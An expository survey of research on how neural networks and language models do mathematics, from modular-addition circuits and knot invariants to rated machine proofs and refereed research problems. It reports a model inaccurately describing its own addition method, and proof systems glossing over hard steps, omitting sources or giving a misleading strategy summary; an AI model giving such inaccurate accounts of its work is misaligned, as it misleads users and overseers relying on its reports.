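In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition mod 59 and found that they did not all learn the same method. The Clock, their name for the method Nanda and colleagues had described, has to multiply one number's position by the other's. A transformer can do this with its attention mechanism, which controls how information moves between symbols. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention so that it no longer responded to the input, the network still learned to add, but by a different method they call the Pizza.

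The Pizza method averages the two positions, which gives the point halfway between them. On an ordinary clock face, the points halfway between 2 and 4 and between 1 and 5 both lie in the direction of 3, and the point halfway between 8 and 10 lies in the direction of 9. All three pairs add up to 6 on the clock, and their halfway points fall on the line from 3 to 9. Every total has its own line through the centre, so the network only needs to find which line the halfway point is on to get the total.

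This breaks down when the two numbers sit opposite each other. The halfway point of 12 and 6 is the centre of the clock, and so is that of 3 and 9, although the totals differ. In the formula for the score, the Pizza has an extra factor:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor falls to zero as the numbers approach opposite positions. The network makes up for this by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite. It got 32.8 per cent of sums right when the researchers left it only one circle, and 91.4 per cent with three.

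The strength of the Pizza network's answers depends on a − b, which is unrelated to the total. Zhong and colleagues used this dependence to tell the methods apart. When they isolated one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in that network's scores, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula. Other networks ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel or used no circles. Perfect accuracy therefore shows little about how a network reached its answers, even on a task this simple.

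How different the methods are depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that they share a single abstract algorithm. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) gives some support for a common core, since it found the same waves and trigonometric identities in an image generator that had learned to add numbers given as pictures.

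### 36 + 59

Unlike these networks, a language model can answer questions about its own work. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic compared one such answer with what happened inside the model, the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from October 2024. They built a replacement model that imitates the original but uses 30 million "features", units that often stand for something recognizable, such as a number ending in 9. They then traced which features led to a given output and checked the result by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

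Researchers found that a model adding 36 and 59 uses two pathways at the same time. One estimates the size of the total, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 feeding into a feature for a sum near 92. The other handles only the last digits, and a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leads to one for "ends in 5". Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so the model answers 95.

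When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn to do at school. But when they traced how the model produced the 95 in this same conversation, they found the two pathways again, and neither carries a 1. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add in a different way.

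The reply is wrong about what the model did, but it is a good explanation of why 36 + 59 is 95. It is arguably better than a true account, because carrying works for numbers of any length, while "about 92 and ends in 5" does little to help a reader add other numbers. So a model that cannot report its own method may still explain the mathematics, at least where its training text contains many explanations to imitate. For a new theorem, it would have to work out a reason from the finished proof.

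The model also used the hidden method for more than one kind of sum. The feature for 6 plus 9 was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. It was active again in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year, 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998. Such reuse is to be expected when a network shares its parameters across problems, but the model's text contains no mention of it.

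These findings come from one small model doing very simple arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, that they chose their examples from the successes, and that the replacement model copies the original imperfectly. They offer the cases as proof that such mechanisms exist, not as evidence of how common they are. Haiku also answered without writing out any steps first. A model that writes a long chain of thought before answering may carry the 1 in the text and use it in the next step, so the text would be part of the method. The study also does not isolate the effect of a correctness reward, since Haiku probably learned small sums mainly by predicting text.

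### From a prediction about knots to a theorem

People can also extract structure from a trained network and turn it into new mathematics. In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space. Mathematicians distinguish knots by invariants, quantities that stay the same however the loop bends, as long as it isn't cut. One invariant, the signature σ, is a whole number that comes from algebra. Others come from geometry, because the space around most knots has a natural hyperbolic (negatively curved) shape that mathematicians can measure. Nobody knew of a connection between that shape and the signature.

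Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, suspected such a connection and trained a network to predict a knot's signature from geometric measurements. The network was right for 78 per cent of knots it had not seen, against a baseline of 25 per cent, and was never off by more than 2. This was good evidence that a connection existed, but it did not show what the connection was.

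The team then calculated how sensitive the network's error was to a small change in each measurement. It was most sensitive to three numbers that describe the cusp, a doughnut-shaped surface around the knot. These are a real number λ and the real and imaginary parts of a complex number μ. A new network that received only these three did as well as the original.

The mathematicians in the team combined the three numbers into one quantity, the natural slope:

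slope = Re(λ/μ) = λ · Re(μ)/|μ|²

The natural slope has a geometric meaning. Consider a path that starts on the meridian, a loop around the thickness of the knot, and crosses the surface at right angles to it. When the path returns to the meridian, it has gone once along the length of the knot, minus some multiple of a turn around it. That multiple is the natural slope, and it need not be a whole number. Google DeepMind (2021) credits the sensitivity analysis with guiding the topologist Marc Lackenby to this idea.

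A straight-line fit based on the slope alone also predicted the signature with 78 per cent accuracy, matching a network with three layers of 300 units. Once mathematicians had this short formula, they no longer needed the network. A patient mathematician with a computer and enough scatter plots might have found the formula without it, but the network saved a good deal of searching among the measurements.

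The team's first conjecture was that two constants c₁ and c₂ exist such that every hyperbolic knot satisfies

|2σ − slope| < c₁ · vol + c₂,

where vol is the volume of the space around the knot. Several large collections of knots agreed with this. The team then built special knots out of braids in order to break the conjecture, and some of them did. What the mathematicians went on to prove, in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (2021), includes another measurement, the injectivity radius inj, which is small where the space becomes very narrow:

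|2σ − slope| ≤ c · vol / inj³.

The false conjecture had fitted those collections of knots well, so rewarding a system only for agreement with typical examples would not have pushed it to reject the conjecture. The network's results showed that there was a relationship to find and roughly where to look. People thought of the slope, found the exceptions and wrote the proof that explains why the relationship holds.

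Davies and colleagues also describe a case in which the network contributed more. Mathematicians attach a polynomial, called a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial, to certain pairs of permutations, and an old conjecture holds that it can be computed from a particular graph without knowing the labels on the graph's edges. A network learned to predict the polynomials from unlabelled graphs with fair accuracy. The team found that one type of edge appeared more often than expected in the parts of the graphs that most affected its predictions, even though the network had never received the labels that distinguish the types. This clue led the mathematicians to a way of splitting each graph into two pieces, and they proved a formula that computes the polynomial from those pieces. Choosing the split still required the labels. They conjectured that other splits of the same kind work too, which would remove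 that need, and checked this on about three million graphs without proving it.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

The chess system AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, rewarded only for the results of its games. It plays better than any human but gives no reasons for its moves. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether strong players could learn from AlphaZero's internal workings.

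Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared its internal activity along a line of play it preferred with its activity along a line it rejected. They looked for a direction v, a list of weights on the network's units, such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

for the activity z⁺ on preferred lines and z⁻ on rejected ones, with as few non-zero weights as possible. Each such direction was a candidate for a concept. They kept a candidate only if another network could learn it from example positions and then choose AlphaZero's moves more often in new ones. They also dropped candidates that the records of human games already seemed to cover.

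Four grandmasters then attempted puzzles based on the remaining concepts, looked at the moves AlphaZero preferred, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, from 33 to 58, from 25 to 42 and from 38 to 44. These percentages are consistent with only 12 puzzles per stage for three of the players and 16 for the fourth, whose gain would then be a single puzzle. The players may also have improved partly because they got used to the kind of position in AlphaZero's puzzles, which only a comparison group could rule out.

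The grandmasters saw AlphaZero's moves in positions that the researchers had selected as related, and had to work out what the positions had in common without a verbal explanation. Their higher scores suggest that they learned something they could use in new positions, which is what a transfer test measures. But they may have learned to recognize good moves without being able to say what made them good, as AlphaZero had.

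Such concepts may not always translate into familiar terms. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify human concepts, such as control of the centre, from its early layers with up to 85 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strength. The drop could mean that those layers contain ideas chess players have no words for yet, or a mass of useful detail that no concept would summarize.

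## Measured differences between machine and human proofs

A finished proof is easier to study than the network that wrote it. Researchers can count the words, calculations and cited theorems in a proof and compare it with another proof of the same result. They have done this for contest problems and for the whole of Euclid's *Elements*. None of their measures is a direct test of whether a proof explains why its result is true, but some come closer than others.

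### Rating correct proofs

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, introduced ProofRank, a benchmark of 382 difficult high-school competition problems. Each problem has a known final answer, which makes checking cheaper, but the model must still write a full proof. ProofRank ignores the chain of thought and rates the finished text on five qualities:

- Conciseness is how little of the text one could cut. A language model shortens the proof as far as it can without changing the argument, and the researchers divide the old word count by the new one. A 600-word proof that shrinks to 200 words scores 3, and a lower score is more concise.
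- Computational ease is how far a proof avoids brute-force algebra, long lists of cases and other heavy calculation.
- Cognitive simplicity is how easy the argument is to follow, given the techniques it uses and the non-obvious connections a reader has to make.
- Diversity is the variety of methods among a model's correct solutions in four attempts at a problem. If a share p of them uses a given method, that method contributes −p log p to the score. Four solutions by one method score 0, and two solutions by each of two methods score log 2, or about 0.69.
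- Adaptivity is how often a model can write a correct proof by a method that the researchers name, which they take from human solutions.

OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b did the shortening, judging and grouping. Its judgements matched those of human annotators 82 per cent of the time on computational ease and 85 per cent on cognitive simplicity. It was also one of the 13 frontier models ranked, but its judgements don't seem to have been biased towards its own proofs, since these got one of the lowest ratings for simplicity.

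Some problems need heavy calculation whatever the method, so the researchers compare two models on the same problem instead of scoring each proof alone. They convert the results into ratings with the formula developers use for human preferences. A model that leads by 400 points wins about 73 per cent of comparisons. Petrov and colleagues treat only adaptivity as a quality everyone should want more of. A beginner may need detail that an expert would cut, and a long calculation may leave fewer gaps than a slick argument.

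ProofRank compares two proofs only if both reach the right answer and justify their steps. Without this rule, the ratings changed a great deal. GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 93 per cent of the problems, lost 376 points for computational ease, while Step-3.5-Flash, which solved 34 per cent, gained 326. Many of Step-3.5-Flash's wrong solutions were sweeping, high-level arguments, which scored well on every quality. A reward for explanation would also favour such arguments unless it required correctness first. The correctness filter made 13 mistakes in a sample of 200 solutions, and in ten of these it accepted a proof that left out an important step.

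The table gives the ratings of seven of the models.

| Model | Problems solved (%) | Conciseness | Computational ease | Cognitive simplicity | Diversity | Adaptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.4 | 1944 | 1609 | 1256 | 1135 | 1619 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3 | 1295 | 1566 | 1338 | 1236 | 1484 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.0 | 1973 | 1636 | 1306 | 1246 | 1431 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.7 | 165 | 1027 | 1169 | 1287 | 1264 |
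| GLM-5 | 49.1 | 850 | 829 | 1182 | 1132 | 1139 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.9 | 1144 | 988 | 1266 | 1311 | 1049 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 29.3 | 1051 | 1414 | 1215 | 1175 | 1011 |

The models differ most in conciseness. Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs are on average 3.5 times as long as necessary, because the model keeps restating the goal and spelling out obvious steps. The models differ much less in diversity and cognitive simplicity. The judge would prefer the top model to the bottom one on simplicity only 65 per cent of the time.

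The three most accurate models have the top ratings for every quality except diversity. Among the other models, accuracy is a poor guide to style. Qwen3.5-397B solved the fewest problems of the 13 models but ranked fourth for computational ease, apparently because it looks for neater ideas in geometry where other models calculate. Across all the models, the rank correlation between accuracy and adaptivity is 0.89, as expected, because a wrong proof counts as a failure to adapt. For the other four qualities, the correlation is between 0.2 and 0.4, which could easily be due to chance with only 13 models.

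### Insight and brevity

Three of the researchers and an outside annotator with olympiad experience also judged pairs of solutions for insightfulness, meaning whether a solution introduces ideas or techniques that transfer to other problems. Insightfulness is closer to explanation than any of the five rated qualities, but Petrov and colleagues left it out of the ratings. The annotators agreed fairly well, averaging 85 on a scale where opposite preferences score 0, a preference against a tie scores 50 and identical verdicts score 100. Guessing would score about 50, or somewhat more if both annotators often recorded ties. The outside annotator judged only 22 pairs, so the average mostly measures agreement among colleagues who had discussed the project.

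The rated qualities are only loosely related to these judgements. Cognitive simplicity had a correlation of 0.28 with insight, and conciseness was nearly unrelated to anything else. The annotators hardly agreed on conciseness (58 on the same scale), since different solutions are wordy in different places.

In one pair of solutions, the longer one was also the more insightful. The problem is to place as many rooks as possible on a 2025 by 2025 grid so that no rook attacks four others, where a rook attacks the nearest rook in each direction along its row and column. The answer is 8,096, the number of cells on the border. Gemini 3 Flash's solution divides the rooks into overlapping sets, counts them by inclusion and exclusion, and then corrects for the first and last occupied rows. Step-3.5-Flash's solution, which is about a quarter longer, matches each rook in the interior with an empty cell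 on the border. Such a rook must be the first or last in its row or column, so the border cell beyond it in that direction is empty. No two rooks are matched with the same empty cell, so there can't be more rooks than border cells.

Both annotators called the longer solution more verbose, more elegant and more insightful. Its idea also extends easily. In a cube of n by n by n cells, where a rook can attack in six directions, each interior rook again leaves one surface cell empty, so if no rook may attack six others, the maximum number of rooks is the number of surface cells, n³ − (n − 2)³. Counting by inclusion and exclusion would involve three overlapping families of rooks and much more bookkeeping. A reward for brevity would have favoured the shorter solution, although the annotators found it harder to follow and heavier on calculation.

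Two proofs that explain equally little can also differ in how much calculation they need. For a problem about an isosceles triangle, GLM-5 and Qwen3.5-397B both used coordinates. Qwen placed the origin at the midpoint of the base, which saved some work by using the triangle's symmetry. The annotators judged Qwen's solution easier to compute and more elegant, but rated the two equal on insight because neither has an idea beyond the calculation.

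### Methods that people and models choose

The researchers also grouped machine solutions with human solutions from public forums and official competition sources. On average, 24 per cent of a model's correct solutions matched no human method in the collection, and 31 per cent of the human solutions matched no machine method. In number theory, the models often used obscure results from the literature. In geometry, they often used complex numbers, trigonometry or coordinates, and 47 per cent of GPT-5.4's solutions had no human match. Petrov and colleagues warn that their collection of human solutions is incomplete, so an unmatched solution may not be new.

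The preference for coordinates and similar tools is what one would expect if training favours general methods whether or not they explain why a result is true. But people who post olympiad solutions are unusual in prizing neat geometry, and a comparison with engineers, for example, might give a different result.

Models also tend to reuse the same method when they attempt a problem more than once. To measure the diversity of methods, the researchers used only problems that people had solved in at least three ways. In four attempts at such a problem, GPT-5.6 Sol used 1.42 different methods on average.

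### Asking for a different style

Petrov and colleagues then instructed 11 of the models to change one quality at a time. The table shows how this affected the rating for that quality and the percentage of problems solved.

| Instruction | Median change in rating | Median change in accuracy (points) | Largest loss for any model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier to follow | +66 | −1.8 | 14.7 |
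| Harder to follow | −262 | −1.1 | 11.8 |
| Less calculation | +250 | −2.3 | 13.4 |
| More calculation | −181 | +0.5 | 13.4 |
| Shorter, mildly worded | +634 | −5.5 | 15.6 |
| Shorter, strongly worded | +1,114 | −10.9 | 31.7 |

Nearly every model changed its proofs in the instructed direction, but not always by much. A gain of 66 points means the judge would prefer the new proofs to the model's ordinary ones only about 54 per cent of the time. Models were much better at shortening their proofs, but accuracy fell because they sometimes skipped difficult steps or asserted them without proof. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already one of the most concise models, lost the most accuracy.

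Requests had a larger effect on the choice of method. When the researchers asked for several distinct methods in one answer, GPT-5.6 Sol's average number of methods rose from 1.42 to 3.05. When they named a particular method, it succeeded in 91 per cent of cases, compared with 23 per cent for Qwen3.5-397B. At least for the strongest models, then, what a model writes unprompted is a poor guide to what it can write. But a user who wants a geometric proof instead of a coordinate proof has to know that one exists before asking for it.

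No model was instructed to show why a result holds. The experiments with method come closest to this, since one proof of a theorem may explain it better than another, but the researchers did not check whether the additional methods were more insightful than the first.

### Euclid's *Elements*

*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared machine proofs with a single human source, Thomas Heath's English translation of Euclid's *Elements*. The work contains 465 propositions in 13 books, and the researchers' edition lists what each proof cites. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proved all 465 propositions three times, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved them once each. For every proposition, the model received the statement and a list of what it could cite: the definitions, the earlier propositions, the postulates (assumptions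 about geometry, such as that one can draw a line between any two points) and the common notions (general principles, such as that equals added to equals give equals). It did not receive Euclid's proof, although the proof was very likely in its training text.

To compare two proofs, Li and colleagues used the Jaccard similarity of their citations, which is the number of items that both proofs cite divided by the number that at least one of them cites:

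J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Suppose Heath's proof cites four theorems, and a machine proof cites three of these and one other. The two proofs share three items out of five, so J = 0.6. Suppose another machine proof cites all four of Heath's theorems, plus six definitions and common notions that Heath leaves unstated. It shares four items out of ten, so J is only 0.4, even though the argument may be the same.

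The three runs of Opus averaged a similarity of about 0.68 with one another and about 0.37 with Heath. Li and colleagues conclude that the models have a stable style of their own, but much of the gap comes from the number of citations. Heath's proofs cite about 4 items each and Opus's nearly 8, so even if Opus cited everything Heath cites, the similarity would be only a little above 0.5. The runs of Opus cite similar numbers of items, so this limit does not apply between them.

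An AI judge found that most of the machine proofs followed the same argument as Heath's. The share was about 73 per cent for Opus, 93 per cent for Fable 5.1 and 65 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Most of the Opus proofs that followed Heath's argument differed from his only in how detailed their citations were. Two of the researchers checked 18 of the proofs classed as using a different argument and confirmed the classification in every case, though they called four borderline. They did not check a sample of the proofs classed as using the same argument. Opus departed from Heath's argument more often when Heath's proof was long, in 69 per cent of cases for the longest proofs and 10 per cent for the shortest.

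### Building from the ground up

The proofs differ most clearly in what they cite. Definitions, postulates and common notions make up about 40 per cent of Opus's citations but only 13 per cent of Heath's. Li and colleagues call the machine style "building from the ground up", because the models argue from foundations instead of relying on later, established results.

That description fits some of the evidence better than the rest. Opus cited more earlier theorems than Heath did, about 4.6 per proposition against 3.5 when worked out from the totals, and it also cited a large number of foundations. Some of the difference arises because the instructions asked the models to list every element they used, whereas Euclid wrote for readers who could see for themselves when two equal lengths had been added to two others.

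Other evidence does suggest a real preference for early material. Even when only theorems are counted, the machine proofs cited earlier parts of the *Elements* than Heath's did. In the Opus proofs that took a different route from Heath's, an average of 47 per cent of the items that only Opus cited were upstream of Heath's proof, meaning that the theorems he cited depended on them directly or through other theorems. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that both proofs often rest on the same logic but start at different levels. The figure is hard to judge without knowing what chance would produce, because a great many later results in Euclid depend on the earliest ones.

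Li and colleagues also told GPT-6 Astra to prefer established theorems, but this had almost no effect on its style. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, was 0.047. Giving the model a table of theorem statements from earlier books helped more (d around 0.2), but foundations still made up 42 to 48 per cent of its citations.

This result may not conflict with ProofRank, where instructions changed nearly everything, because the two studies used different kinds of instructions. A model can shorten a proof or use a specified method by following the request directly. To cite the right established theorem, it has to know which of several hundred would help, and a general preference for such theorems isn't enough. This would also explain why the table helped more than the instruction. But the experiment involved only one model and a handful of prompts,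 so it only weakly supports the researchers' suggestion that the style is intrinsic.

### Proposition 5.18

Proposition 5.18 shares no citations at all between Heath's proof and the machine proof, so its similarity is zero. In modern notation, it says that if a : b = c : d, then

(a + b) : b = (c + d) : d.

Heath's proof assumes that this is false. Then (a + b) : b = (c + d) : x for some magnitude x that is larger or smaller than d. Proposition 5.17, the converse of 5.18, gives a : b = (c + d − x) : x. Since a : b = c : d, Proposition 5.11 gives (c + d − x) : x = c : d. If x is smaller than d, then c + d − x is larger than c, so x is larger than d by Proposition 5.14, a contradiction. The other case is similar. Commentators have long pointed out that Euclid assumes without proof that such an x exists.

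The machine proof goes back to Euclid's definition of proportion, in which a : b = c : d means that for all positive whole numbers m and n, ma is greater than, equal to or less than nb exactly when mc is greater than, equal to or less than nd. A direct proof from this definition can compare m(a + b) with nb by subtracting mb from both, which leaves ma to compare with (n − m)b. Similarly, comparing m(c + d) with nd reduces to comparing mc with (n − m)d. If n is larger than m, the two comparisons agree because a : b = c : d. Otherwise, m(a + b) is greater than nb and m(c + d) is greater than nd, so they agree again.

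The direct proof arguably explains more. It shows that adding b to a, and d to c, changes every comparison in the definition by the same number of copies on each side. Reading the subtraction backwards proves Proposition 5.17, which Heath's proof has to cite. Citing foundations is therefore not evidence that a proof fails to explain. On Steiner's theory it could even be a good sign, because a definition may state the property on which the result depends. In other cases the established theorem provides the explanation, and a proof that rebuilds it from definitions makes the reason harder to see. The percentage of foundational citations doesn't distinguish these cases.

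### A baseline of one text

Heath's translation represents one ancient way of writing geometry. Li and colleagues acknowledge that proofs by other mathematicians would show more fully how much people vary. If several geometers proved the same propositions under the same instruction to list everything they used, their similarity to Heath might also be near 0.37. Until someone tries this, the figure measures only how similar some models' proofs are to those in one book.

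A result from software verification suggests that the conventions of writing matter. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reports on a model that wrote formal proofs about seL4, an operating-system kernel, in the proof language Isabelle. The model proved 341 theorems, and 94 per cent of its proofs differed from the human ones. Yet its proofs applied an average of 6.0 methods, lemmas and definitions, compared with 6.1 in the human proofs. People and the model wrote for the same checker, so neither could leave out a step the checker needed. The averages cover only the theorems the model proved, which may be the easier ones.

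### Five olympiad problems

A smaller comparison has the advantage that people read each pair of machine and human proofs closely. In *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, Le Duc and Liberti (2025) had one copy of OpenAI's GPT-5 write proofs for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad while other copies looked for faults. The system produced proofs for five of the six problems, which Le Duc and Liberti compared with published human solutions.

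| Problem | Words in human proof | Words in machine proof | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 321 | 1,105 | The machine proof misses a shortcut |
| 2 | 495 | 490 | The human proof uses geometry, the machine proof complex numbers |
| 3 | 320 | 604 | Same structure, but the human proof leaves more to the reader |
| 4 | 599 | 690 | Almost none |
| 5 | 434 | 434 | The human proof is neater, the machine proof more detailed |

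The machine proofs are about 50% longer in total than the human ones, and two thirds of the excess comes from problem 1, where the model missed an idea. In problem 3, the model's proof is longer because it spelled out steps that the human writer had skipped, which some readers would welcome. The clearest difference in explanation is in problem 2, where the two proofs are almost the same length but Le Duc and Liberti found the human one geometrically clearer. However, they had told the model to use complex numbers, so the comparison doesn't show which method it would have chosen.

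In problem 5, the human proof shows that a quantity can lie anywhere in an interval that starts at zero, while the machine proof sets it to zero, which is all the proof needs. Le Duc and Liberti remark that the human version contributes more knowledge, although the proof doesn't use the extra knowledge. A reader who wanted to change the problem might well need it. However, only the machine proof justifies a claim of uniqueness that both proofs make.

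These are two readers' impressions of five pairs. The readers judged all five machine proofs correct, but Lean had certified only the proof for problem 3. Their paper opens with a notice not to treat any of the proofs as correct until the checking is finished.

### What the measures capture

The citation lists of two valid proofs of Proposition 5.18 have nothing in common, so a citation list does not necessarily show what a result depends on. An idea is easier to notice in a proof with little calculation and simple reasoning, as in the solution about rooks, but such a proof may not contain an idea worth noticing.

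The automatic measures would barely distinguish the induction proof for the sum of the odd numbers from the proof by layers, since both are short and involve little calculation. A judge has to think about problems that the proof doesn't mention to notice that only the proof by layers leads on to cubes. The annotators presumably did something like this when they judged insight, which may be why their verdicts were so weakly related to length.

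None of these studies compares a model with its own reference model, so none can show that correctness rewards caused a particular style. The models also differ in their training text, the examples they learned to imitate and the human preferences used to train them. Researchers could run ProofRank on one model before and after reward training. The theory of training predicts that, without a penalty for drift, the variety of methods will usually fall, and the diversity score could test this. People would still have to read the proofs to find out whether the remaining methods explain more or less than the ones that disappeared.

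## Blind refereeing of research-level proofs

Olympiad problems and Euclid's propositions have well-known proofs, which may be in a model's training data. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, instead uses problems that its contributors have solved but not yet published. In 2026 it gave AI systems three batches of ten such problems and had specialists referee the answers to the second and third batches.

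For the first batch, in February, the organizers posted the problems online and gave companies and the public a week to work on them. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the models together solved at least six of the ten. But some solutions were nearly impossible to check, and the organizers could not always tell how much humans had helped the models. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that public models confidently offered proofs of all ten problems, but only two held up under expert review. Nobody formally graded the solutions, so this batch provides little evidence about how well they were written.

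### The second batch

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter test, held in May and June. Each contributor supplied a problem from their own research, with a proof of at most eight pages that needed some nonstandard insight. They also stated in advance what was new in the proof, how it worked and how hard it had been to find. The organizers tried the candidate problems on several leading models and kept only those that the models failed to solve.

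The four systems tested were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, programs that call existing models many times to draft, check and revise an answer. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty experts then refereed the solutions, with two or three experts assigned to each. The experts didn't know which system had written each solution, but they knew that all the solutions came from machines, so the test was not a blind comparison with human proofs.

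Referees chose from four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject. The first two counted as a pass. A mathematical gap was minor if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix it without another check. The organizers also told referees not to rate a correct and comprehensible solution below minor revisions, "however bad the exposition or citations". A pass in this batch is therefore a judgment about correctness, and evidence about explanation has to come from the referees' comments.

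| System | Main model | Problem 1 (computability) | Problem 2 (geometry) | Overall place | Cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Minor revisions | Minor revisions | 1 | 3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Minor revisions | Minor revisions | 2 | 4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Minor revisions | Minor revisions | 3 | 117 |
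| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reject | Reject | 4 | 1,014 |

The overall rankings come from Castelvecchi (2026), *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*. Two systems had technical faults. ProofCouncil returned nothing on Problem 6, and the Princeton team reported that timeouts had corrupted parts of its run.

Seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one system. Castelvecchi credits ProofCouncil with six. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* credits it with six or seven and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with four or five, giving ranges because some answers fell on the border between minor and major revisions. On Problem 5, about a randomly driven heat equation, one system found a correct argument that differed from the human proof and impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on Problem 4, in metric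 geometry.

### A connection that the proof missed

Problem 3 is the best documented case of a correct solution that left out the structure behind it. Some non-negative weights add up to 1, and each has a coin that lands heads with probability p when tossed. The problem is to find the values of p for which the weights whose coins land heads add up to at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights.

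Some values of p are easy to rule out. With two weights of 1/2 and p between 1/2 and 1, both coins must land heads, which has probability p², less than p. Three equal weights rule out every p between 1/3 and 1/2 in a similar way.

The contributors, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, wrote in their advance statement that the main novelty of their proof was a link to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture. The conjecture is that if n numbers have a non-negative sum and n is at least 4k, then k of them chosen at random have a non-negative sum with probability at least k/n. Subtracting 1/n from each of n weights that sum to 1 gives numbers that sum to zero. For these numbers, the conjecture means that k randomly chosen weights add up to at least k/n with probability at least k/n, which is the statement in Problem 3 with p = k/n and a fixed number of heads. A further argument handles independent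 coins. Mathematicians have worked on the conjecture for almost 40 years, and one of their partial results settles Problem 3 for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

ProofCouncil ruled out the same values of p and proved the inequality for p = 1/k, for every positive whole number k. It also proved the case p = 2/k when k is at least 6, which appears to be new. Its main tool was a criterion about colourings that, after a trivial rescaling, is a case of the conjecture. ProofCouncil did not make this connection, so it missed the partial result that would have extended its solution to all small p.

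All three referees judged the mathematics correct and novel, and recommended minor revisions. The proof used the right structure, but readers could not learn from it what else was known about that structure or how far the result extended. The proof therefore fails to explain by the working definition, though this standard is demanding here, since the contributors themselves said that spotting the link takes unusually wide knowledge.

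### What the referees said about the writing

Problem 2 is about Möbius bands, made by giving a strip of paper a half twist and joining its ends. Richard Schwartz had proved that a strip of width 1 must be longer than √3, settling a conjecture that had been open for almost 50 years. For First Proof he replaced the smooth paper with a band of triangles that may each be distorted in a prescribed way. The task was to prove that √3 is still the limit, meaning that no shorter band works and that bands only slightly longer do.

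All three successful systems adapted Schwartz's published proof for the first half. Two never cited it, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited it only as background to the second half. ProofCouncil followed the proof line by line in places and kept its labels. These omissions matter for explanation as well as credit, because a reader who doesn't know an argument's source can't look up its motivation or see that the same idea settled a related problem.

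For the second half, ProofCouncil constructed a band from six triangles. The construction surprised the referees and impressed them once they had worked it out, which took some effort because none of the systems drew figures. Moonshot instead approximated a known smooth band by flat pieces through a long calculation, which one summary of the reports describes as inelegant and lacking "conceptual explanation". Both solutions received the same grade, minor revisions, so the four-level scale did not distinguish a new object that a reader can build from a calculation that merely reaches the required bound.

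A referee of ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 1 called the passage setting out the proof's strategy "at best misleading and at worst simply a false description". The technical details were all correct and did not rely on that passage. The steps of a proof can therefore be reliable even when the accompanying explanation is wrong.

Moonshot and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro gave similar arguments for Problem 1, but the referees found ChatGPT's much better written. Moonshot's text was sometimes so pedantic that they lost the train of thought, and it proved statements that no mathematician would have bothered to prove. They judged ChatGPT's text the best of the four and perhaps slightly better than typical human writing. Moonshot runs on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and cost $189 for this problem, compared with $13 for the model alone. In this one pair, the extra drafting and checking went with worse exposition, and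 the main model's training cannot explain the difference because both used the same model.

### Routine steps and difficult steps

Abouzaid and colleagues describe a recurring complaint that the solutions treated routine parts "in meticulous detail while glossing over the most difficult steps". Some appealed to "standard arguments" for a crucial statement, and some cited papers that did not contain the needed result.

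One suggested cause is the training text. Textbooks and papers repeat routine steps many thousands of times, giving a model many examples to imitate, but they don't contain the new step in a research proof. This idea fits fairly well with which problems the systems could solve. They did best when a problem resembled published work, as with the Möbius band. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from the existing literature. Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team said that in some of those cases the systems lacked one critical and unexpected idea.

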